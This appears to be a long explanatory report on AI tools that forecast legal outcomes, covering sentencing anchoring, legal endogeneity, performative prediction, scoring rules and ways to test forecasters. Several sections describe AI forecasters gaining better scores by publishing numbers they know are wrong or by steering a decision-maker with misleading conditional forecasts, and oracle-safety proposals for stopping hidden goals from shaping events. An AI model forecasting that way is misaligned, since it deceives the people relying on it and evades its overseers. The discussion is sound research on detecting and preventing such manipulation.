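China's Supreme People's Court requires judges to search for similar cases before they decide, according to *Investigating the Influence of Legal Case Retrieval Systems on Users' Decision Process* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). A list of similar cases works as an informal forecast because it shows a judge what sentence other judges would probably give.

Wang and colleagues asked 94 criminal law students to sentence defendants in four real cases, and excluded five who finished too quickly. For each case, the students saw six similar cases and their sentences. The researchers randomly varied whether these included extra harsh sentences, extra light ones or an even mix. The table gives the average sentence in months.

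| Crime | Lighter examples | Even mix | Harsher examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | 6.7 | 5.7 | 7.3 |
| Robbery | 32.9 | 37.1 | 49.6 |
| Rape | 30.5 | 34.0 | 38.7 |
| Murder | 136.5 | 135.1 | 161.5 |

Compared with the even mix, harsher examples raised the average sentence for robbery, rape and murder by 14% to 34%, all statistically significant increases. Lighter examples had no significant effect. All the examples were real cases, so a search tool could influence sentences by changing which cases it listed first. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that most of the students had no practical experience of sentencing, and experienced judges might be harder to sway.

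Evidence from working courts is harder to interpret. In Shanghai, prosecutors use a system called "206" to find similar cases and suggest sentences. Wu and Lin (2026), in *When Algorithms Meet Justice*, report that judges accepted 75.8% of prosecutors' sentencing recommendations made with AI support and 65.6% of those made without it. They don't describe random assignment, so prosecutors may have used the system more often in routine cases. The system may also have helped prosecutors predict what judges would have done anyway.

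Wu and Lin found signs that the forecasts influenced prosecutors, who struggled to depart from a suggested sentence once they had seen it. Prosecutors may also show defendants the forecast when negotiating guilty pleas. Defence lawyers have no access to the system and often don't know that the prosecution is using it.

Judges may also follow a forecast because departing from it could get them into trouble. The Diplomat (2019) reported that some Chinese courts had tried to develop software that warns a judge's superiors when a judgment differs sharply from similar cases. The European Chinese Law Research Hub's *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (2026) argues that judges now start from a recommended outcome and look for precedents to justify it. If that is common, a forecast could be highly accurate mainly because judges feel they have to follow it.

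### Claims that could change the law

Even if judges ignored every forecast, the parties' reactions could affect the law, because courts can rule only on the disputes that people bring. Charlotte Alexander (2023), in *Litigation Outcome Prediction, Access to Justice, and Legal Endogeneity*, warns that the law could become "endogenous", meaning that its past outputs become its inputs. Lawyers would choose cases that resemble past winners, using tools trained on old decisions. Courts would then see fewer new arguments, and their decisions would reinforce the old pattern. Alexander calls this "super stare decisis", after stare decisis, the principle that courts follow earlier decisions.

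Her main example is a 2005 case, *Elisa B. v. Superior Court*. The California Supreme Court had to decide whether a woman owed child support for twins whom her former partner had conceived by artificial insemination during their relationship. The statute referred only to a mother and a father, and the question was new to the state's courts. The court drew analogies with earlier cases, including some about parents with no biological link to the child, and ruled that she had to pay.

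Alexander doubts that a forecasting tool would have made those analogies. Language models have improved much since she wrote, and a current one might well suggest the same argument. But it would have no record of how California courts responded to that argument, so it might still give the claim a low chance of success. A lawyer who relied on the forecast could turn the client away.

Stiglitz makes a related argument about *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision against racial segregation in schools. Thurgood Marshall, who argued the case for the families, doubted that a majority of the justices would overrule the precedent allowing segregation. Stiglitz thinks a model trained on the Court's past decisions would probably have forecast defeat. Because Marshall went ahead despite his doubts, Stiglitz expects heavy reliance on forecasts to slow legal change but not stop it. The greater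 loss may be ordinary cases in which a court would have adjusted a rule slightly to fit new facts.

Suppose the bakery's claim depends on a new legal argument with a 10% chance of success. Going to judgment would cost the owner $15,000 for an expected award of $10,000, so an accurate forecast would lead her to drop the claim. If she had mistakenly put her chance at 25%, she would have gone ahead. Some changes in the law may therefore depend on people who are too optimistic about their cases.

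When a dispute settles, the public also loses a judge's explanation of the law. Stiglitz suggests that with fewer published opinions, the law could become less clear and forecasts less accurate. More disputes might then reach court and produce new opinions, which could partly reverse the slowdown.

### What predictability is worth

The main reply is that predictable law helps people avoid disputes. If the contractor can find out cheaply that it will be liable for skipping a wiring test, it has a reason to do the test, which may prevent the fire. Stiglitz accepts this benefit, along with the savings from settlement, and argues that the best level of predictability lies between none and complete.

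Testing new arguments in court is expensive. If 20 owners each bring a different new argument with a 10% chance of winning, about two will succeed. At $15,000 a side, the 20 lawsuits will cost $600,000, or $300,000 for each new rule, before any appeals. That is worth paying for a rule that prevents hundreds of fires, but not for one that affects only a few people or turns out to be worse than the old rule.

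Better forecasts could also bring more unusual cases to court. Alexander suggests that lawyers could fill most of their caseload with likely winners and use the income to take risks on the rest. Forecasting tools might also reveal promising claims that most lawyers overlook. She gives the example of a personal injury lawyer in Florida who discovered by accident that his clients had claims for unpaid wages, and built one of the country's busiest practices in that field. Lawyers who work for a political or social cause may take a case despite a low forecast because they want to change the law.

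### How to tell whether legal change is slowing

Trials were becoming rare long before forecasting tools existed, so a fall in the number of judgments wouldn't show that forecasts are slowing legal change. Stiglitz cites Issacharoff and Marotta-Wurgler's finding that state courts were deciding fewer disputes over electronic consumer contracts, a trend that critics link to private arbitration. Lawyers were also cautious before forecasting tools were widely available. Alexander and two colleagues found employment lawyers in that period moving from discrimination claims towards wage claims, which were easier to prove.

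Better evidence would start with law firms' records of the clients they turn away. If forecasts are responsible, firms that adopt a tool should begin to refuse more new or unusual claims than similar firms without one. Courts should then receive fewer such claims in the areas of law where lawyers use the tools most, and judges in those areas should create, narrow or overrule fewer rules than judges elsewhere.

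A researcher could test whether forecasts discourage unlikely claims by using one unchanged model to score complaints filed before and after forecasting tools spread. Suppose claims with less than a 20% chance of winning fell from 10% of complaints to 5% in areas where lawyers rely on forecasts, but stayed at 10% elsewhere. That would suggest forecasts were having this effect. The researcher would still have to read the complaints to identify claims that might have changed the law, because most claims with a low chance of winning are weak and wouldn't have done so.

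If the remaining claims with a forecast 10% chance of winning started to win 20% of the time, that might mean judges are more willing to change the law than the model's old data implied. But the win rate would also rise if lawyers had dropped the weakest of these claims.

Self-represented lawsuits have risen recently, and AI may be bringing more claims to court overall even if forecasting tools make lawyers choosier about cases. But more claims don't necessarily mean more new legal arguments, and a person without a lawyer may struggle to take a promising argument as far as an appeal.

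### Who controls the data

Courts can make their decisions easier or harder to forecast by controlling what they publish, including when they tell the parties which judges will hear an appeal. According to a 2011 guide that Stiglitz cites, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., generally named the judges about two months before the hearing, while three other appeals courts waited until the morning of the hearing. The Washington court had hoped that early disclosure would encourage settlements.

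Courts could also stop naming the author of each opinion or stop publishing dissents. The Court of Justice of the European Union already issues a single unsigned judgment without dissents, so a model has no individual votes to learn from. Stiglitz warns that such changes could affect the decisions as well as the forecasts. They would also make it harder for the public to hold individual judges to account.

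Withholding judges' names would probably matter less in ordinary lawsuits, where judges' past records added little to the accuracy of Lera and colleagues' system. It would not hide who will decide a US Supreme Court case, since all nine justices normally take part. Lawyers who often appear in a particular court would still know its judges' habits, so withholding names might most hurt people who depend on public data.

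Article 33 of France's 2019 justice reform law prohibits anyone from reusing the identities of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices. People can still forecast cases from the facts and the law, but the ban also covers research on whether a particular judge treats some groups unfairly.

As further safeguards, Wu and Lin suggest that judges form an initial opinion before they consult an AI system, and that defence lawyers have the same tools as prosecutors. Alexander proposes that law firms never reject a client solely because of an algorithm's output, and that government lawyers bring some of the cases that private lawyers avoid.

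Rules about court records don't apply to private arbitration, where the institution may hold the only large collection of past awards. The American Arbitration Association trains the Simulator on its own collection. An outside researcher would need the association's permission to use the same data to build a rival forecaster or check whether the Simulator favours one side.

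## What is an honest forecast when the forecast changes the outcome?

A forecaster is normally honest if she publishes what she believes, but this rule is harder to apply when her belief depends on what she publishes. If a funder will pay for the bakery's expert witness only after an encouraging forecast, the owner's chance of winning depends on the published number. The forecaster could publish a number that will still be right after everyone has read it. However, there may be no such number or more than one, and a forecaster paid for accuracy can often earn more by publishing a number she knows is wrong. She can avoid much of this problem by making a separate forecast for each way people might respond, but that requires more data and a different way of paying her.

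### Forecasts that come true after publication

In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani asked whether a public forecast could come true even though people reacted to it. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, they contrasted public forecasts with private ones, which have no effect on events. Herbert Simon took up the same question for election forecasts that year. If R(p) is the true chance of an outcome after someone publishes the forecast p, a correct public forecast is a fixed point, a number for which

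R(p) = p.

All three found that a fixed point exists whenever R is continuous, meaning that the true chance never jumps when the forecast changes slightly. Simon showed why with a graph that has the published forecast on the horizontal axis, the resulting chance on the vertical axis, and a diagonal line where the two are equal. The curve of resulting chances starts on or above the diagonal at a forecast of 0% and ends on or below it at 100%, because a chance can't be less than 0% or more than 100%. An unbroken curve must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point is correct. A theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer extends the result to forecasts with more than two outcomes.

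Suppose that publishing a forecast p of the bakery owner's chance of winning attracts funding for her case, and that her true chance becomes 0.2 + 0.4p. Publishing 50% makes her true chance 40%, and publishing 20% makes it 28%. The forecast equals her true chance only at one third. This fixed point is unique because each extra percentage point in the forecast raises the true chance by less than a point.

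When people react more strongly to a forecast, several forecasts can each be accurate once published. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Worried readers withdraw their money, and in the example a published forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would match the resulting chance of a run. The 60% forecast is fragile, because publishing 65% instead would produce a chance of 66%, and a newspaper that kept correcting its forecast to match would raise it towards 90%.

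A forecast of whether a dispute will go to trial may have no fixed point, meaning no figure that stays correct once both sides have seen it. Suppose that when a tool puts the chance of a trial at 50% or more, the likely cost alarms both sides and they usually settle, so the chance falls to 10%. When the tool gives a lower figure, each side holds out because it expects the other to give way, and the chance rises to 80%. Every possible forecast is then wrong by more than 30 percentage points.

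The jump at 50% causes this. If the parties reacted gradually, so that a forecast of p made the chance of a trial 0.8 − 0.7p, a forecast of 47% would be correct. One insurer whose software settles every claim above a cut-off can produce a jump, but the average reaction of many insurers with different cut-offs is probably smoother. Switching at random between forecasts just below and just above 50%, as in Perdomo's method, could make them right on average, but each would still be wrong by at least 30 points.

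### Why a wrong forecast can score better

Suppose the forecaster knows that the owner's true chance will be 0.2 + 0.4p, and that she will have to pay the Brier penalty. Her expected penalty is

(0.2 + 0.4p)(1 − p)² + (0.8 − 0.4p)p² = 0.2 + 0.2p².

This is smallest when p is zero.

| Published chance | True chance afterwards | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.200 |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.222 |
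| 50% | 40% | 0.250 |
| 100% | 60% | 0.400 |

The forecaster gets her best score by announcing that the owner has a 0% chance of winning, although she knows that an owner who receives this forecast will win 20% of the time. The earlier proof that the Brier score rewards honesty doesn't apply here, because it assumed that the forecast doesn't affect the result.

As in ordinary scoring, the expected penalty is the squared gap between the forecast and the true chance, plus the uncertainty of the result. Here, though, the forecast affects both parts. At the fixed point, the gap is zero and the uncertainty is 0.222. If the forecaster publishes 0%, the squared gap adds 0.04 to her expected penalty, but the uncertainty falls to 0.16 because a claim with a 20% chance is easier to predict than one with a 33% chance. Her total falls from 0.222 to 0.20 because her forecast lowers the owner's chance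 of winning.

With a stronger claim, the forecaster would err in the other direction, so her error is not a bias against the bakery. If the true chance were 0.4 + 0.4p, the fixed point would be two thirds, but she would do best to publish 100%, and the owner would then win 80% of the time.

The log score reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A forecast of 0% would receive an infinite penalty if the owner won, which makes publishing it unattractive. For the original claim, the best-scoring forecast is about 18%, which produces a true chance of about 27%, so the error falls from 20 percentage points to nine.

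### How large the errors can be

Oesterheld and colleagues call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster believes will happen once she has published it. The bakery example is typical by that standard. They proved that, for every strictly proper scoring rule, some reactions have a single fixed point but another forecast scores better. For smooth reactions drawn at random from a broad class, the best-scoring forecast was almost never a fixed point, leaving aside forecasts that give an outcome a probability of exactly 0% or 100%.

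The size of the error depends on how strongly the forecast affects the result. The slope measures this effect as the number of percentage points the true chance moves for each one-point change in the forecast. For yes-or-no forecasts under the Brier score, the error can't exceed half the slope. The slope in the bakery example is 0.4, so the limit is 20 percentage points, and the forecaster who publishes 0% reaches it.

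Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts with five possible outcomes, using 948 randomly generated reactions. The error, measured as the straight-line distance between the published probabilities and the true ones, averaged 0.10, and about half of the errors were between 0.04 and 0.14. Because the reactions were random, these figures don't show how large the errors would be in litigation. Nobody seems to have measured how much a published forecast changes a party's chance of winning in court.

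For yes-or-no questions, a different scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to a fixed point as the designer wants. In a simple version of the rule that Oesterheld and colleagues use, the forecaster's score is

e^(Kp)(1/K + 1 − p) if the claimant wins, and

e^(Kp)(1/K − p) if she loses.

K is a positive number that the designer chooses, and higher scores are better. If the forecast doesn't influence the outcome, the forecaster still does best by publishing her belief. If it does, and the true chance depends on the forecast as in the bakery example, her forecast is off by the slope divided by K. With K set to 40, she would publish 35% and the owner's true chance would be 34%.

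The drawback of this accuracy is that the forecaster has little reason to be careful about evenly balanced claims. When K is 40, the rule penalizes a small misstatement almost 800 times as heavily when the true chance is 67% as when it is 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every rule with such a guarantee has a version of this defect, which they compare to paying an expert millions of dollars near one probability and a few cents near another. An AI system trained with such a rule might forecast evenly balanced disputes badly, and those are the disputes in which the parties most need help.

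Disputes also have at least three outcomes: a win, a loss and a settlement. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that with three outcomes, no proper scoring rule can keep the error as small as the designer wants for every possible reaction to the forecast. With two outcomes, the forecaster can only go too high or too low, and a rule can penalize both errors heavily compared with the gain from steering the result. A third outcome lets her also shift probability among the outcomes in a direction where small errors lower her score only slightly. If that shift pushes the dispute towards a more predictable ending, her score improves overall.

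It doesn't help to ask two yes-or-no questions instead, such as whether the dispute will settle and who will win if it doesn't. If one forecaster receives both scores, their total is still a scoring rule for three outcomes. But the theorem is about the worst-case reactions to a forecast. The unavoidable error shrinks roughly in proportion to the forecast's influence, so a forecast that hardly affects a dispute can still be nearly honest under the usual scores.

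### Audits and repeated disputes

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds an auditor who can examine the forecaster's work and fine her. The expected fine grows with the gap between her forecast and the outcome's original chance, before she published anything. In one of Chan's models, publishing the forecast moves the true chance part of the way from the original chance towards the forecast. The bakery example fits this model if the original chance was one third.

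If the expected fine equals the squared gap, the forecaster's best choice rises from 0% to 28%. Larger fines bring it closer to one third. But Chan proved that under a strictly proper scoring rule no fine, however large, makes the original chance exactly the best choice, unless that chance is 0%, 50% or 100%. Paying her a flat fee instead of scoring her accuracy solves this, because only the fine then depends on what she publishes, and she does best by publishing one third.

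However, the auditor has to recognise a dishonest forecast. That may be possible if the forecaster has left a memo with a different number, but Chan acknowledges that an inaccurate forecast can look as plausible as an accurate one. A flat fee also gives the forecaster no reason to study the case carefully, and it is unclear what a fine would mean for an algorithm.

Chan's standard of honesty can also conflict with the fixed-point standard. In another of the models, confident forecasts push the true chance back towards 50%, as might happen if the favourite's lawyers relaxed and their opponents prepared harder. If the original chance was 90%, publishing 90% would reduce it to about 64%. Chan would call that forecast honest, but Oesterheld and colleagues would not.

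Boeken and colleagues take aim at the reward for predictability itself. If the person who scores the forecast could subtract the uncertainty of the result, only the squared gap would remain. In the bakery example that is (0.2 − 0.6p)², which is zero at one third. She doesn't know the true chance, but she can estimate the squared gap from several disputes that received the same forecast:

(w − p)² − w(1 − w)/(n − 1),

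where n is the number of disputes and w is the share that claimants won. On average, this equals the true squared gap, even with only two disputes.

The method assumes that a correct forecast exists and that the disputes are similar enough to react in the same way. It can't score a forecast for a single bakery fire, and it requires knowing who won each dispute, which settlements conceal. If there are several fixed points, it gives them all an expected score of zero. The forecaster then has no financial reason to prefer any of them, so the choice has to be made on other grounds.

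### Five approaches to one negotiation

Suppose the owner claims $100,000 and each side would spend $15,000 to reach a judgment. She would win 80% of the time with an expert witness and 30% without one. A funder will pay for the expert if her published chance of winning is at least 50%. Without a forecast, the funder relies on its own judgment and pays for the expert in one such claim in five, which gives the owner an average chance of 40%.

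Forecasts of 30% and 80% are both fixed points. The table assumes that the owner and the insurer believe the forecast and equally split the savings from settling.

| Approach | Published forecast | Owner's chance afterwards | Likely result of the talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower fixed point | 30% | 30% | Settlement for about $30,000 |
| Higher fixed point | 80% | 80% | Settlement for about $80,000 |
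| Forecast as if it would stay secret | 40% | 30% | Settlement for about $40,000 |
| Conditional forecast | 80% with an expert, 30% without | 80% if the funder pays | Settlement for about $80,000 if the funder pays |
| Narrow range | 30% to 40% | 30% | Settlement for $30,000 to $40,000 |
| Wide range | 30% to 80% | Depends on how the funder reads it | Possibly no settlement |
| No forecast | None | 40% on average | Depends on the parties' own estimates |

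**One option is to publish a fixed point.** Oesterheld and colleagues use fixed points as their standard of honesty because readers can rely on them. If a forecast isn't close to a fixed point, the true chance could be much higher or lower than the published one. But in this negotiation, two forecasts are equally correct, and the choice between them is worth $50,000 to the parties.

A forecaster who wants a good Brier score would choose 80% over 30%, because her expected penalty would be 0.16 instead of 0.21. The insurer would then pay $50,000 more because strong claims are easier to predict than moderately weak ones, and nobody could accuse her of publishing a false number. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that when a yes-or-no question has several fixed points, the best-scoring one is always the highest or the lowest.

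Some of the most detailed work on who should choose comes from research on AI oracles, systems that only answer questions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others, proposes a "Scientist AI" that would predict events without having goals of its own. It argues that such a system must have only one valid answer to each question, because any leeway could let hidden goals shape events through self-fulfilling prophecies.

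*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between a predictor, which estimates what would happen after each possible announcement, and a separate program, which decides what to release by following written rules that people can audit. If there are several fixed points, meaning forecasts that would be correct once announced, the program chooses among them. If there are none, it can publish the number that comes closest to being correct or withhold an answer. The paper defines honesty as being "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic", so an honest predictor can be mistaken as long as it doesn't choose its answers for their effects.

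Written rules make the choice visible, but someone still has to write them. The design allows, for example, a rule that prefers the announcement with the lower predicted risk of harm. That might work for a bank run, which almost everyone wants to avoid. But in the bakery's negotiation, 30% is bad for the owner and 80% is bad for the insurer, so the rule's author would be deciding whose loss counts as harm. Publishing the forecast that comes closest to being correct can also be of little use. In the example where no forecast of a trial is correct, that forecast would be just under 50%, and 80% of the disputes would then go to trial.

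One option is to forecast what would happen if the forecast stayed secret. Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke developed this idea in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017). In their scheme, a random event occasionally erases the oracle's answer before anyone can read it, and the oracle is rewarded for accuracy only on those occasions. Influencing people can't increase its reward, because nobody reads the answers that are scored. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) also discusses self-fulfilling prophecies as a danger of purely predictive AI.

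The secret forecast for the bakery is 40%. Once the tool publishes it, the funder declines to pay and the owner's chance of winning falls to 30%, so the parties settle for about $10,000 more than the claim is now worth. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that anyone reading the forecast knows its premise, that no one will read it, is false. The approach protects against steering but can leave the reader with the wrong number. It works best when the forecast will have little influence, or when the reader wants a baseline for judging that influence.

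The tool could publish **conditional forecasts** of 80% with an expert and 30% without one. The funder could then see that an expert would add about $50,000 to the expected award and decide whether to pay for one. Climate scientists similarly forecast temperatures for several levels of emissions. Conditional forecasts can also help when an ordinary forecast has no fixed point. For example, the tool could give the chance of a trial if the parties open talks and the chance if they hold out.

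The conditions have to cover every way the forecast can affect the result. If the insurer might respond by hiring its own expert, the tool needs four forecasts instead of two. With ten such yes-or-no conditions, it would need 1,024. If the 80% figure comes from past cases, and funders mostly paid for experts in strong cases, it will also be too high for this owner.

Heitzig argues that choosing among several fixed points (forecasts that would be accurate once published) is itself an act, and that an AI system with hidden goals could exploit that choice. A system should therefore publish a range that follows from a fixed rule. The range must still be right if a reader believes only part of it, and it must exclude probabilities that no reading of it would bring about. The system should also state how it expects the forecast to influence the outcome.

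When people react in fairly simple ways, Heitzig's smallest range runs from the chance without a forecast to the fixed point a reader would reach by starting there and repeatedly adjusting for people's reactions. For the bakery, that range is 30% to 40%, which omits the 80% that the owner would want to know about. Heitzig gives the example of a startup whose chance of success could settle at 10%, 80% or 90%, depending on what investors read. If the chance without a forecast is 40%, the smallest range includes 10% but not 80% or 90%. Heitzig defends leaving out the higher figures in such cases because a reader who starts from the chance without a forecast won't reach them.

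A wider version of the rule gives a range that covers all the fixed points, which for the bakery is 30% to 80%. But if the owner focuses on 80% and the insurer on 30%, they will disagree by $50,000 about what the claim is worth. That is more than the $30,000 they would save by settling, so they could end up in court even though the range is honest. It would help to add a sentence about the forecast's influence, such as "the higher figure applies only if someone pays for an expert", which would make the range much like a conditional forecast.

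One option is to **decline to answer**, as Bengio and colleagues' design can do when a forecast seems too risky. Refusing avoids a false statement, but it can still affect the outcome. In the earlier example, where the owner started at 75% and the insurer at 40%, they would go to court because they had no forecast. And if the tool refuses only when a dispute has several fixed points, an experienced funder will infer from a refusal that its own decision could be decisive.

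For this negotiation, the conditional forecast seems best. It gives the funder the information it needs and leaves the decision to people with a stake in the case. When there are too many possible responses to list and only one fixed point, a reasonable alternative is to publish that number with an estimate of how far publication has moved it. A secret forecast can also be honest, but only if the tool clearly labels it as a forecast of what would happen if nobody read it.

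### Conditional forecasts need different incentives

A forecaster can also manipulate people with conditional forecasts. Boeken and colleagues give a numerical example, applied here to the bakery. Suppose the owner can choose between a jury trial, which she would win 50% of the time, and arbitration, which she would win 25% of the time, and she picks whichever has the higher forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the owner picks the jury trial and the forecaster's expected Brier penalty is 0.25. If the forecaster publishes 20% for the jury trial and 25% for arbitration, the owner picks arbitration and the expected penalty falls to about 0.19.

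The lie halves the owner's chance of winning. The outcome doesn't reveal it, because the jury trial never takes place and the 25% forecast for arbitration is correct. Boeken and colleagues proved that the usual scoring rules can't prevent this kind of manipulation in general.

One remedy is to link the forecaster's pay to the owner's result. If she receives 1% of any award, she expects $500 from a jury trial and $250 from arbitration, so she wants the owner to choose well. A small bonus for accuracy, always less than the $250 difference, then gives her a reason to state the chance for the jury trial correctly. This assumes that the owner follows the forecast and that whoever sets the bonus knows the smallest possible difference between the options. It would also work poorly for a forecast that both sides will use, because the insurer would have good reason to distrust a forecaster who gets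 a share of the award.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) uses competition between two forecasters instead. Both make conditional forecasts, and each one's reward is her own score minus her rival's. If both are honest, steering the owner to arbitration improves both scores equally, so neither gains. Hudson proved that the owner can then identify and choose the option she prefers. The scores cancel most simply when both forecasters know the same things. A forecaster who knew much more about arbitration than her rival could expect to outscore her there, so she might still want the owner to choose it.

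### What training rewards

These arguments concern a forecaster who understands her influence and tries to maximise her score. Whether an AI system behaves like that depends partly on how its developers train it. A system trained only on finished cases can't improve its training score by changing them. The civil litigation model of Lera and colleagues and Stiglitz's Supreme Court model were both trained this way, so their training did not directly reward influencing anyone.

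Such a system can still be wrong once people use it. If its data come from before anyone published forecasts, it will learn the secret forecast, which is 40% for the bakery's negotiation. It will then predict what would happen if nobody saw the forecast, though its developers may believe it predicts what will actually happen.

Developers can also train a system on results that its own forecasts have influenced, and what it learns to forecast depends on the training method. Oesterheld and colleagues distinguish two methods, which give different forecasts for the claim with a true chance of 0.2 + 0.4p. If each update treats the latest results as given and moves the forecast towards them, as in the retraining described earlier, the forecast settles at one third. If the system instead tries many forecasts and keeps whichever earns the best average Brier score, it settles at 0%. Both methods use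 the same claims and the same scoring rule, but only the second rewards the system for influencing the results.

A developer can also reward influence by accident. Suppose a developer runs two versions of a tool on live claims, one that publishes one third and another that publishes 0%, and keeps the one with the lower Brier score. Over enough claims, the developer will keep the version that publishes 0%, even if both were trained only on old cases. Under Bengio and colleagues' design, developers therefore may not choose between versions by their accuracy after release. They can add new results to the data for a later system, but only as ordinary observations.

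Oesterheld and colleagues warn that even a model trained with the right rewards may learn a different goal and pursue it in new situations. Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous predictor would have to make many coordinated errors, which training would be unlikely to produce by chance. They prove a limit on the probability that training produces such a predictor, but the limit is low only if their assumptions about training hold. Their paper sets out requirements for the system but doesn't test a finished one.

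Direct experiments are scarce. In a toy environment, Hudson trained models to make conditional forecasts for a decision-maker. Changing the reward so that the models competed made the forecasts more accurate and the decisions better, and it could stop models that had already learned to manipulate the decisions from doing so. Nobody seems to have looked for the same behaviour in a legal forecasting tool.

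## How can a forecaster be tested once people act on it?

Once lawyers and insurers use a forecasting tool, it influences the results it is judged against, so its accuracy may not show whether it helps or harms. The best ways to test it are to record forecasts before anyone sees them or to show them only to randomly chosen parties. Neither method reveals who would have won the disputes that settled, so a thorough test also needs neutral evaluators to read a sample of those files. Researchers have run randomized trials in a few courts, but the best examples of file review come from medicine.

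### Why a good record can mislead

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) give a hypothetical example in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. A hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients, so it uses a model to pick those likely to live longest. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, and doctors stop treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond best to radiotherapy, so these patients now die even sooner, and the model separates them from the other patients better than before.

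The same thing could happen in litigation. Suppose a funder pays for an expert witness in every claim it backs. Half the claims have good documents and win 70% of the time, and the other half depend on a single witness and win 50%. The funder then adopts a tool that forecasts these win rates exactly, and stops paying for experts in claims forecast below 60%. Without an expert, the single-witness claims win 20% of the time. The overall win rate falls from 60% to 45%, but the tool's AUC, which measures how well it ranks claims, rises from 0.60 to 0.75.

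A calibration check would catch this at first, because forecasts of 50% now come true only 20% of the time. But if the developer retrains the tool, it will forecast 20% for these claims and look well calibrated too, even though the 20% is correct only because the funder acts on it.

Conversely, a useful warning can make a forecaster look inaccurate. Suppose the funder had never paid for experts, but now uses the tool to find weak claims and pays for an expert in each. The single-witness claims then win 50% of the time instead of the 20% the tool forecast. Claimants are better off, but the forecasts look far too low. *When Predictions Shape Reality* points out that people may stop trusting a forecaster after this kind of success, for example when a warning about a pandemic leads to measures that contain it.

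Van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, then using it has not changed any group's chance of the predicted outcome. Either the doctors treat each group as before, or the changes in treatment make no difference to that chance. The researchers conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions.

That conclusion doesn't carry over to every legal forecast, because a forecast of who would win in court can help people settle without changing who would win. In the earlier example of 1,000 disputes, the tool was perfectly calibrated in both rounds, yet it nearly halved the number of judgments. The proof also assumes that researchers see every patient's outcome, but courts decide only some disputes.

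Some forecasts prevent anyone from learning whether they were right, even if they don't change the result. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes forecasts that change an outcome from those that change only how it comes about. If a lawyer drops a claim because a tool gives it a 5% chance of winning, the client gets nothing, which is probably what she would have got in court. But she would also get nothing if the lawyer dropped a claim whose true chance was 50%, so the result doesn't show whether the forecast was accurate.

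### Sealed forecasts

The simplest safeguard is a sealed forecast, which the forecaster records but shows to nobody involved until the dispute ends. A developer could deposit a dated list of cases and forecasts with a court or a university. The list has to be complete, or the developer could later publish only the successes.

Sealed forecasts can't influence the parties, and they rule out leakage if the developer seals them before the decision. Sealed forecasts of how a dispute will end can be tested fairly on every dispute, but those of who would win in court can be scored only on the disputes that courts decide, so the selection effect remains.

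They also don't show what will happen when people read the forecast. In the earlier negotiation over the expert witness, a forecast was correct only until it was published.

Conditional forecasts are harder to check. Boeken and colleagues distinguish between forecasts for actions that people might take after reading them and forecasts for actions that people never take. No result can confirm or refute the second kind. For example, if funders never pay for an expert when a claim has only one witness, nobody can check a forecast of how such claims would do with an expert.

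### Withholding forecasts at random

To measure a forecast's effect, a researcher needs to compare similar disputes with and without it. A good forecaster gives higher forecasts to stronger claims, so comparing disputes that received high and low forecasts isn't enough. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning yes-or-no predictions by coin toss and checking whether the outcomes differ. In real disputes, that would mean telling some people at random that they will lose. Giving genuine forecasts to a random half of the disputes and none to the rest would be more acceptable.

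Gower-Winter and Krempl also estimate how many cases such a test needs. If an outcome occurs at rate a in one group and rate b in the other, the number of cases per group is about

N = 3.84 × (a + b)(2 − a − b) / (2(a − b)²).

The formula gives 190 disputes per group if forecasts raise the settlement rate from 40% to 50%, and about 4,600 if they raise it only to 42%. A trial with that many disputes would still miss the effect about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes roughly twice as many. A tribunal with 500 suitable disputes a year could therefore detect the ten-point effect in under two years, but would need 38 years to detect the two-point effect.

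Random assignment works best if it applies to whole law firms, insurers' offices or courts. An insurer that saw forecasts for half its claims might apply what it learned to the other half, which would hide part of the effect. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a similar design for medicine, in which some caregivers get the model and others don't. This design requires more cases, because cases handled by the same lawyer tend to have similar results. If each lawyer has 20 cases and the correlation between their results is 0.05, the trial needs almost twice as many cases as one that assigns cases individually.

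An experiment with four groups could also compare forecasts that go to both sides, only the claimant, only the defendant, or nobody. This would directly test whether a private forecast makes settlement less likely. The Mexico City experiment didn't test this directly, because the workers who saw forecasts alone were at an earlier stage than the parties who saw them together.

The disputes without forecasts are also useful for retraining. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes updating a medical model with results from a "holdout set" of patients whose treatment it didn't guide. A larger holdout set makes the next model more accurate but leaves more patients without the current one. The paper gives methods for choosing the size and tries them on a risk score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

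In the example of 1,000 disputes, if forecasts were withheld from half, courts would decide about 25 strong claims in that half and five in the other. But those 25 would be no more representative than the strong claims that reached court before the tool existed, because withholding forecasts removes only the selection that the forecasts cause.

### Weighting the cases that courts decide

Researchers can try to correct for the remaining selection by weighting each judgment by one divided by the chance that a court would decide that kind of dispute. If courts decide 2% of strong claims, each judgment on a strong claim represents 50 strong claims. The table applies this weighting to the 96 judgments in the second round of the example.

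| Type of claim | Judgments | Share that courts decide | Weight | Disputes represented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 10 | 2% | 50 | 500 |
| Close | 80 | 40% | 2.5 | 200 |
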